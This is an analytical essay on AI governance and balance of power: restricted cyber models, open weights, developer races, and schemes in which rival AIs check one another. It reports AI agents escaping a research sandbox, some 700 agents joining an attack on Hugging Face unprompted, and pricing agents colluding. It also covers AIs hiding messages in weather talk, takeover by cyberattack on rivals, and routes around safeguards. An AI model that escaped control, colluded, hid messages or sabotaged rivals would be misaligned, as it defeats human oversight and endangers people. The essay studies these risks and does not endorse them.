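OpenAI was one of the first to object to Anthropic's approach. A week after Mythos appeared, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred identity checks and objective criteria, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

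In September, however, OpenAI chose a small group to test Astra's full cyber functions. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident in the model's safeguards, so it had not entirely abandoned its earlier principle, but it found gatekeeping hard to avoid once its own model was dangerous enough.

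Gatekeepers can also favour their own customers. Fortune describes sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. Large companies can pay for help and are easy to vet, while a small town's water utility may be just as vulnerable but much less attractive as a customer. OpenAI has partly addressed this by committing $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others.

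Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many approved defenders still faced high refusal rates before GPT-5.6-Cyber was released in August. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict these refusals, since a request to examine a flaw often doesn't show whether the sender wants to fix it.

The Stimson Center argues more broadly that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies while diverting money and attention from better defences. It grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but does not want such restrictions to become the norm for AI releases.

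Events in June made this worry more plausible. On the 9th, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos technology that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also switched users to a weaker model if it suspected them of distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers, but at first it did not tell them. After researchers complained, it made these switches visible too. On the 12th, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

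The government apparently believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, which is reasonable whoever was right about Fable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

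Glasswing therefore offers some support to both camps. A short restriction gave defenders such as Mozilla time to make real repairs. But customers could lose access to the restricted models overnight because of a decision that neither they nor Anthropic had any chance to contest.

### Should companies publish their models' parameters?

Nobody can take back an open-weight model, so a hospital running its own copy in June would have kept it whatever Washington decided. The hospital could also keep its patients' data on its own computers, and a developer in a poorer country could adapt the model to a local language without negotiating with an American company. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, whereas usually only the company's own staff have full access to a closed one. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to dominate AI.

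The Stimson Center adds that a large community may find problems that a single company misses, as often happens with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters the way a programmer can read source code to see what it does. Open models still have an advantage, because outsiders can run many more experiments on them than on closed ones.

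The strongest argument against open-weight releases is that nobody can take them back. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attempts to defeat its protections. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, cannot watch how people use their copies, and users can train the safeguards away. If the model has a new and dangerous ability, its release ends the adaptation buffer (the time to prepare before the ability spreads) for everyone at once.

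Both arguments are correct, and which matters more depends on what attackers already have. Researchers call the extra danger from a release its "marginal risk". This risk is small if an open model does nothing new, but may be large if it is the first open model with a dangerous ability. This favours delaying the release of open models until defenders have had time to prepare. Toner approves of the present pattern, in which open models match the best closed ones only after a lag.

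The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the leading ones. By that estimate, an open model as capable as Mythos would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. But the lag exists mostly because open developers are behind, not because they chose to wait for hospitals to fix their computers. If an open developer took the lead, somebody would have to persuade or force it to delay publication, and it would be much harder to argue for doing without central control.

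### When defence cannot catch up

An adaptation buffer is useful only if people can build adequate defences before it runs out or soon afterwards. For some capabilities, that might take decades, or no affordable defence might exist. A longer buffer would then only postpone the disaster.

Biology is the most likely source of such a capability. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while the disease keeps spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs more than information. He also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, and can track dangerous materials.

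This reply is good as long as those steps remain difficult. It is also a form of nonproliferation, but of materials instead of AI. A DNA supplier that checks its orders interferes with far fewer people than an official who monitors everyone's computer, so even a firm opponent of central control might accept such checks.

If attackers could also get round the checks on materials, a government would have only unpleasant choices. It could try to restrict the capability permanently, but as the necessary hardware became cheaper, it would need something close to the surveillance in Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Or it could stop developers from creating the capability at all. Toner's distinction between the frontier and fixed levels of ability suggests that this would be much easier early on, when only a few companies could build the model and inspectors could find their data centres, and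 would get harder every year after that.

But officials would have to recognise a dangerous capability before any model had it. If they guessed wrong, they might also stop AI from helping to invent the missing defence. Developers could try the narrower remedy of removing particular dangerous knowledge from their models. Narayanan and Kapoor object to removing knowledge that also has good uses, but their objection is weak when almost nobody needs that knowledge for defence.

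Even Buterin allows for central control as a fallback. In a 2025 essay on d/acc, he suggested that if legal liability proved insufficient, governments could equip industrial AI chips to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. The bodies could then cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. They would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not use the system to favour one company.

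Loss of control is harder still. Toner does not claim that adaptation buffers would solve it, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and expect many of the same defences to work against misaligned AI. OpenAI's repairs in September support their view for present systems, since ordinary security engineering closed the gaps through which its agents had escaped. But OpenAI was able to study those escapes and try again, which might not be possible if a superhuman system escaped.

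Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures, including open releases and wider competition, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that stops subsidizing open models cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

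## Can rival AI developers stay evenly matched?

People who rely on competition to keep AI in check assume that no developer will get so far ahead that the others together cannot constrain it. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to overpower all rivals a decisive strategic advantage, and a company, a government or an AI system might gain one. An ordinary monopolist must obey the courts and can lose its customers, but the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both.

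In a 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", in which a single AI ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. In the first future, the AI's builders get only one chance to make it safe, and coming second by a month is as bad as coming second by ten years. In the second, people can learn from a faulty first AI when they build the next, and a company that is a few months late only loses some business. Open competition makes sense only in the second future, because a single dominant AI would control what people could own.

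Whether rival AI developers can stay evenly matched depends on how large the first lead is, how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next, how long each round of improvement takes, and how quickly a developer can turn its AI's abilities into power.

### When a small lead grows

Suppose that AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and that a follower repeats everything the leader does, L months later. If an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, capability grows exponentially and doubles every d months. The leader is then always L/d doublings ahead, which makes it 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

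A lead can therefore become much more important even if the number of months between the developers doesn't increase. The leader reaches the faster pace first and completes four monthly doublings before the follower reaches that pace.

If an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader's ability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower that lags by a time L has ability 1/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (T − t + L)/(T − t), which rises without limit as t approaches T. But if doubling an AI's ability makes it improve only about 1.4 times as fast, ability grows as the square of time and the follower gradually catches up in relative terms. The table assumes a four-month lag in each case.

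| Effect of doubling an AI's ability | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| Improves about 1.4 times as fast | 2.25 after one year, 1.19 after four years |
| Improves twice as fast | Always 2 if doubling takes four months, always 16 if it takes one |
| Improves four times as fast | 1.33 a year before T, 2 four months before, 5 one month before |

Nothing real can grow to infinity, so the leader would run short of chips, electricity or new ideas before T, and the follower would then start to catch up. Even in the last case, the lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to hold the others back.

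The formulas also treat ability as a single number, but there is no agreed definition of "twice as capable". According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the length of time AI systems can work on their own doubles every four months. An AI that can do tasks 16 times as long may be far more useful, but it would not necessarily be 16 times as good at defeating its rivals.

### How long does a round take?

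In early theories of self-improving AI, capability doubled in hours or even seconds. Millidge doubts this, because today's largest models run slowly by the standards of a computer processor and companies often take three to six months to train a successor. At that pace, a developer with a four-month lead is only about one model generation ahead. Building data centres and power stations takes even longer.

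He also suspects that returns to self-improvement diminish. Companies have to multiply their computing power for each equal reduction in a model's errors. Better algorithms have arrived at a fairly steady rate, even though the number of people looking for them has grown rapidly. His main counterexample is Moore's law, because chips improved exponentially for decades and, as far as he knows, investment didn't grow to match. AIs might also learn new skills without being retrained, as people do, which would avoid the long wait between models. He leans weakly towards a future with many AIs but thinks it would be foolhardy to predict either outcome with confidence.

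Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model starts work on its successor. This would make rounds longer, which could keep the race closer. If a round otherwise took one month, a leader four months ahead would be four rounds ahead. With a 60-day wait, each round would take about three months, and the same leader would be little more than one round ahead. Critics would probably call the rule anti-innovation, but it might help preserve the competition they want. It would have to apply to every leading developer, because the gap would widen if only the followers waited.

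Millidge points out that racing can also keep developers close together. If a single dominant AI would probably be bad, a company that cannot win still does some good by finishing just behind the winner, because the winner then has less time to exploit its lead. This is a reasonable argument for followers to speed up, but not for the leader, and it doesn't account for any danger from the extra haste.

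### Turning ability into power

A developer with much better AI would still need a way to overpower the others. Superior technology is often not enough to win a war, as the United States found in Vietnam. Political influence takes years to build because elections are years apart, and buying up most of the world's computing power would also be slow. Millidge therefore considers a cyberattack the most obvious fast route. An AI that broke into a rival laboratory could delete its models or, less noticeably, add small errors to its code.

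The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". In their basic model, two power-seeking AIs appear one after the other. The first starts planning an attack as soon as it can, and the second starts planning a defence. The first wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the leading developer needs about 30 days to prepare an attack, and a follower 15 days behind needs three days to prepare a defence, the follower is ready on day 18 and survives. Even with an uncertainty of several days, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3 per cent. If the follower is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days to prepare, a single winner is almost certain.

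The model also implies that faster AI can let the leader win even if it helps both sides equally, because it shortens attacks and defences but not a lag that already exists. In another example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the follower is ready after 101 days, one day too late. If scarcer resources made both attack and defence take half as long again, the attack would take 150 days and the follower would be ready in time, after 126.

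Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to take less time than defences, though a defender with enough resources can eventually find nearly all of its own flaws. Millidge thinks computer security generally favours defence, but suspects that a superintelligent attacker would be very powerful.

Recent experience suggests that repairs can be the slow part of defending against AI attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from repairs that had not yet reached users, who are protected only once they install them. Developers can shorten the wait by repairing their systems before a dangerous rival exists, as Project Glasswing's partners began to do.

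The basic model makes the strong assumptions that a successful attack disables its target permanently, a completed defence never fails, and the two AIs cannot bargain. It also has only two AIs, whereas a real leader would have to defeat several rivals. If a leader had a 90 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals in time, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of beating them all. If all five used the same flawed software, one attack might work on all of them, and the chance would stay close to 90 per cent. Diversity among rivals may therefore matter as much as their number.

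Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that having more developers would probably shorten the lags between them, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such AIs. A single project would avoid that difficulty, but it would have no rivals to balance it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, and these would produce still more output. Growth might then get faster as an economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

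Suppose two economies do not trade with each other and produce 60 and 40 per cent of the world's output. If both grow at the same steady rate, they keep those shares. Under the accelerating growth that Davidson describes, the larger one's share rises to 86 per cent by the time its output has grown tenfold, and to 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

However, countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could not outgrow the rest of the world if those other countries traded among themselves. It would first need to produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks it could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would raise the US share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already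 produce more than half.

Cutting off trade would reduce a country's output at first, because no country makes everything it needs. American chipmakers, for example, would have to do without machines from the Dutch company ASML. But if output fell by two thirds and then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, and the country's leaders might accept that temporary loss in exchange for dominance.

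Copying is a more serious obstacle to keeping a lead. A country that is behind can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Davidson expects much of this copying to continue after advanced AI arrives. American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to foreign factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI showed a German manufacturer how to build better robots, Germany would end up with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer.

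Competition within the leading country therefore helps other countries keep up. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a small group that had seized power might make that effort, or the United States and its allies might expand their current restrictions on chip exports to authoritarian countries. Secrets might also become easier to keep once AIs did the research, because fewer people would know them.

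Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as machines and factories, than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimated that such capital would take about a year to double at first. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the world, and its monopoly would probably not last that long. He now considers faster doubling more plausible, but still thinks the scenario is unlikely.

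### How close are the leading developers?

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later models that took the lead by June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. That short median makes the race between companies look closer than it was, because a new leading model often replaced one from the same company. The scores Epoch AI published with its count imply that OpenAI led with successive models from December 2025 until at least early June 2026. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes in which company led between March 2023 and November 2026.

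Some of those changes were also too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken first place for the first time since 2024, with 161 points for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the scores published with Epoch AI's count, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. Each score has an uncertainty range of more than ten points, so the two models were effectively tied.

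The leading companies were still close in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it also passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a second index. The score of 174 may not be strictly comparable with older scores, because Epoch has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

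Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

These lags are modest at today's pace. If ability doubles every four months, a seven-month lag puts the follower behind by a factor of about 3.4. If it doubled every month, the same lag would put the follower behind by a factor of 128.

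Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI warns that this may make some models look more capable than they are. If trailing developers do this more than the leaders, the true gaps are wider than the measured ones.

A bigger problem is that public rankings mostly leave out unreleased models. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. OpenAI has held models back too. A company could therefore look level with its rivals in the rankings when its unreleased models are months ahead, and the rankings will become less informative if companies hold back their best models for longer.

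### Is AI widening the gaps?

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR estimates that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled in a year. People often take both as signs that AI has begun to improve itself.

The share of code written by AI exaggerates its effect on research. If writing code took 40 per cent of a research team's time (an invented figure) and AI reduced this to nothing, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because it would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. METR's estimate is more useful because it concerns progress itself, but it depends on Anthropic's internal data and covers a narrow kind of task.

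Neither figure shows that Anthropic is pulling away. If Anthropic doubled its pace while its rivals kept theirs, its lead would grow by six months every six months. If AI doubled every company's pace, the companies would stay the same number of months apart, though each month would represent more progress. Distinguishing these cases would require the same measurement at several companies. The cluster of releases in November is some evidence against a runaway leader so far, but it doesn't rule one out, because the companies may have better models they haven't released.

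Computing power is a better guide to who could take a large lead later. If AI systems replace human researchers, the size of a country's research workforce will depend largely on how many chips it has. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. China may have somewhat more than official figures show. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia.

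### Can newcomers still enter?

Three evenly matched companies might keep one another from dominating, yet a fourth might still be unable to enter the market. That would satisfy people who fear a decisive strategic advantage, but it would not be open competition. Conversely, one company might stay well ahead in a market that anyone could enter.

Matching an older model is becoming much easier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model took about a seventh as much computing power to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

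But DeepSeek had matched an old model. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released the day before, scored 161. Reaching the frontier requires computing power, which other companies are also buying at a growing rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. To keep buying 1 per cent of it, a company would need to buy about 16 times as much after three years. Cheaper chips would offset part of the cost, but probably not all of it.

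A newcomer can still get close to the leading AI developers, at least when its founder is one of the richest people in the world. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 had matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computing power to train as GPT-5, which scored higher a month later.

Smaller companies have better prospects if they build on other people's models. A start-up can adapt an open-weight model to read medical scans without training one from scratch, and most useful invention may well happen this way. It can also rent one of the leading models. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (roughly, fragments of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2. But none of the flagship models released in November was open-weight, so companies that build on them depend on suppliers that can raise prices,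 withdraw access or copy a successful product.

That dependence would matter more if AI did most AI research, because the best model would then be the main tool for building a better one. Companies sell their models today because they need the revenue. If using a model to build its successor became worth more than selling it, a leading company would have a reason to keep the model to itself, and newcomers would have to do their research with a worse one.

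## Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

In a close race, no AI could ignore all its rivals, but those rivals might not care what happens to people. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance of power and divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. Even if several superhuman AIs stayed evenly matched, people who count on open competition for protection would still need a reason to think that these AIs would restrain one another for people's benefit.

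### Reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, finds a reason in history. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only one method has ever restrained powerful people reasonably well, which is to make them compete and expose one another under rules that limit cheating. Courts set lawyer against lawyer, and markets set company against company. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He wants to extend it to AIs because people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, whereas another AI may be quick enough. It would work roughly like this:

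1. Each powerful AI has a registered identity, tied to a "soul kernel" in one particular piece of hardware. Most of its work may run elsewhere. The kernel serves the same purpose as a driving licence.
2. Customers and other AIs check the kernel before they deal with an AI, and refuse to deal with one that has none. A registered AI may vouch for a weaker one.
3. An AI that exposes another's misconduct earns a reward, such as extra memory or processing power.
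4. An AI that misbehaves can lose its kernel. It must then find another trusted host, offer a better version of itself or live as an outlaw.

Identity matters because nobody can punish an AI that copies itself freely. If a court shuts down one copy, the rest keep running. Brin ties identity to hardware because a clever AI could forge an ID code, and might even defeat a cryptographic ledger that human experts consider secure.

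Brin sees two advantages over ordinary regulation. Nobody would have to list the forbidden behaviour in advance, since AIs could report whatever people turned out to dislike. The watchers would get smarter along with the AIs they watched, while a government agency would fall behind. Brin has since turned the idea into a book, *AIlien Minds* (2026), which he updates almost every month. BIEN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Basic Income (BI)* (2026) summarises the book's conclusion as a "disputation arena" in which competition between individual AIs averts disaster.

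This kind of arena needs a judge, and Brin declines to design a court for beings smarter than he is. Human lawyers can restrain one another because judges and juries follow enough of the argument to decide who is right. Suppose one AI accuses another of hiding a trap in ten million lines of code, and the second replies that the first made it up to win the reward. People could ask a third AI, but then they would have to decide whether to trust that one.

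The scheme should therefore work best for accusations that are hard to make but easy to check, such as reports of software flaws. Human experts could check whether the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview reported were real. An accusation about another AI's intentions would be much harder to test. Brin says he doesn't know whether his proposal will work, but he does say that nothing else can.

### Law instead of shared values

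Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people worry too much about what AIs will want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks what you would look for if you had to retire to a foreign country. You would want low prices, pleasant company and protection from theft and violence, and you probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge a world full of superhuman AIs the same way. If the AIs keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings while the AIs pursue whatever strange projects they like.

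An AI that wanted to rob people would have to weaken shared laws that also protected its own property from other AIs. Checking whether an AI follows rules is also easier than checking its values. An inspector can find out whether a factory dumped paint in a river, but not whether its owners care about clean water.

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a more demanding ideal, in which people could prove that an AI and all its successors would always have benign values. Hanson replies in *Chalmers Reply #2* that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to stay loyal in particular ways. A commenter on that post objects that property is a social convention. This is a serious problem for Hanson's proposal, because conventions last only as long as somebody powerful upholds them. If AIs ran the courts and the police, they might keep respecting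 one another's property but stop respecting people's.

A comment on *Prefer Law to Values* that appears to be Brin's argues that markets became fair only after societies stopped their elites from cheating, so any law that people share with AIs must also prevent one of them from taking control. Hanson's legal order therefore seems to need something like Brin's rivalry among AIs to keep it in force.

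Even if the law held, it would not protect everything. Hanson acknowledges in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that richer neighbours might outbid your descendants for scarce things such as sea views. He observes that similar tastes make this worse, because neighbours who preferred mountains would leave the sea views alone. AIs whose tastes differ from people's might therefore compete with them for fewer things, but nearly any AI would want land and electricity, which people also need.

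### Voluntary cooperation

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the non-profit Foresight Institute, which supports work on advanced technology, combines parts of both ideas. It describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves people fairly well, because it lets millions of specialists cooperate by consent. It proposes admitting AIs to this system one by one instead of building a single AI to run everything. If an AI could achieve its goals only through deals that others accepted, people would have much less reason to worry about those goals.

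The idea that rival AIs could keep one another in check is modeled partly on the American constitution, which sets institutions against one another and gives each official limited powers. Another model is seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system. Each program running on seL4 can access only the memory it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one program does not gain control of the rest. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about the Foresight Institute's work, cites a system built on seL4 that withstood a military hacking challenge as evidence that a system can be resilient even if each of its parts can be broken.

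The post adds that a nuclear-armed country might attack first if it believed a rival was about to build an all-powerful AI. Introducing many AIs gradually would give nobody such a strong reason to strike. The post also lists the dangers of having many AIs, including constant takeover attempts and races that harm everyone who takes part.

Voluntary cooperation requires that nobody can take what they want by force or theft. Computer security is far from good enough to guarantee that, as the escape of OpenAI's agents from its research environment in September showed. Cooperation also requires every participant to be small compared with the rest. An AI with nearly half the world's resources would need others' consent much less.

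### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the polarity problem, want the law to make peace worthwhile for AIs. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), they imagine people and an AI with conflicting goals. Each side has a reason to strike first, either to defend itself against an imminent attack or to remove a future threat from a peaceful opponent. Both sides therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

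Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent AIs from attacking people, because an AI with only that right would own and earn nothing and so have little to lose in a fight. If an AI could trade with people for years, attacking them would mean losing that future income.

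An AI's incentive to keep the peace depends heavily on how much it earns from trade with people. Suppose it earns one unit a year and values each year's earnings 5 per cent less than the previous year's. Its future trade is then worth 20 units (1 ÷ 0.05), so it has reason to attack only if it expects to gain more than that. If people have less to offer and its earnings fall to a tenth of a unit a year, the threshold falls to 2 units.

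People would also have to keep their side of the bargain, because an AI has little reason to save money that a government may confiscate at any time. The rights also carry a risk, because an AI that can own property can buy chips, which would make it more dangerous if the peace failed. Somebody also has to know which AI owns what. A bank could not sensibly open an account for a program if a million identical copies each claimed the balance, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal would probably need something like Brin's registered identities.

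### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), offers a different reason for hope, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an AI with other goals controls 1 per cent. If people have AI of equal ability that serves them faithfully, they can divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the hostile AI. Each group can do whatever the hostile AI does to gain influence, so each should end up with as much influence as it has, and people should keep 99 per cent of the total.

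His main premise, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they will want. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

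The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of making money. If a hostile AI profits by designing better batteries, a loyal AI can design batteries too and pay the profits to its owner. Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable default and uses it mainly to look for ways it could fail. The table lists eight of the eleven he gives.

| How copying fails | Example | Christiano's assessment |
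|---|---|---|
| People cannot align capable AI | An AI that wants paperclips can build a smarter one, but people cannot safely do the same | The most important failure |
| People are fragile | An AI threatens to release a plague that cannot hurt it | Protecting people is possible, but at a cost most would hate |
| People are easy to manipulate | Someone changes what an owner wants, and his loyal AI follows | People could avoid contact with others but may refuse to |
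| Some ideas spread more easily | A simple ideology wins more converts than a subtle one | Matters even before AI is very powerful |
| A minority makes threats | An AI with 1 per cent threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Uncertain, possibly very serious |
| Some AIs are reckless | An AI uses a profitable technology that might kill everyone | Probably a small problem |
| AIs coordinate better | AIs agree on a precise compromise and act as one group | Probably a small problem |
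| People want other things | People spend their money on living well while the AI invests | Probably a one-time advantage for the AI |

As an example of the last failure, suppose the AI spends all of its 1 per cent on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of their 99 per cent on it. The AI's share of influence would then be 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. People would still hold most of the influence, and Christiano suggests they could recover some of the loss by taxing savings.

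Threats and plagues are worse, because people cannot copy them. A paperclip-making AI needs no food or clean air, so people have no equivalent threat to make in return. One reader objected that the AI could also hide, in which case the 99 per cent would not know they had an enemy and could not copy its plan to kill them.

The argument also assumes that most of the powerful AIs are loyal to people, which safety advocates consider the hardest part to achieve. If nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI loyal, open competition will produce many disloyal ones, and people will have no loyal AIs to copy strategies on their behalf. Rivalry between AIs is a poor substitute for solving alignment, though it may help a society that has mostly solved alignment to survive its mistakes.

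### Would the AIs take sides against people?

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although they were supposed to be working separately. The incident shows that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being asked, and that setting agents up to work separately does not guarantee that they will.

We can learn much less from it about rivals. The agents came from one developer and faced the same test, so they had little reason to compete. Apparently nobody had offered them a reward for reporting one another, which is the incentive Brin relies on. About 500 agents did not join, so even closely related agents do not always act alike. To assess Brin's idea, it would be more useful to know whether any of them tried to raise the alarm.

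Copies still matter, because a market with millions of AI agents might run on only a few underlying models. Suppose ten AIs learn of a plot, and each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 0.1 per cent if they decide independently, but 50 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. Brin's arena therefore depends more on the number of different models than on the number of agents. Models from different companies may not be fully independent either, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on answers from other companies' models.

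Rival AIs may not need to communicate to collude. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pricing agents built on the language model GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. If AIs do communicate, people may not understand them. Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave an AI secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the warning. This shows that AIs can pass hidden messages, but not that rival AIs would choose to.

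Brin (2026) accepts that competition can make AIs behave badly. He cites "Agents of Chaos", a study he attributes to Stanford and Harvard, as showing that competing agents drift towards manipulation, collusion and sabotage. He does not say in his summary whether agents from different developers colluded with one another. A more direct test would give such agents a chance to cheat together and reward the first to report it.

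Antitrust authorities break up cartels by letting the first member to confess escape punishment. The same method could work well on AIs. Suppose that ten equally strong AIs plan to seize everything people own and share it equally. Each expects at most a tenth of the property, so people could outbid the conspiracy by promising the first informer slightly more than that. This would be expensive, but far better than losing everything. With only two AIs, people would have to offer more than half. The more AIs there are, the smaller the reward needed to turn one against the others, as long as they really are rivals.

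The informer would have to believe that people would pay and, once warned, could defeat the other nine AIs. Human criminals can never be certain what an accomplice will do, but AIs might be able to prevent betrayal by reading one another's code and proving in advance that none of them would inform. The computer scientist Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied how agents that can read one another's code might cooperate where people would not. The Foresight Institute's post expresses hope that such agents could help people keep agreements, but they could help a cartel for the same reason. *Gaming the Future* recognises the danger that AIs could cooperate more effectively than people because they can make more binding promises.

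### When attack is easier than defence

Rivalry could also fail to keep AIs in check even if most of them sincerely wanted to protect people. Beren Millidge compares a hostile AI to a violent criminal. Most societies survive their violent criminals because law-abiding people far outnumber them and can usually stop them. Similarly, the loyal AIs could contain a hostile one if defence were at least as easy as attack. If attack were much easier, a single hostile AI might do immense damage before the others could respond.

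People could also die in a fight that the loyal AIs won. An AI with copies in several data centres would survive a plague or a ruined harvest that killed many people. AIs might therefore find it easier to defend against one another than to attack, and stay evenly matched for centuries, while people were easier to attack than to defend.

### Competition that selects for indifference

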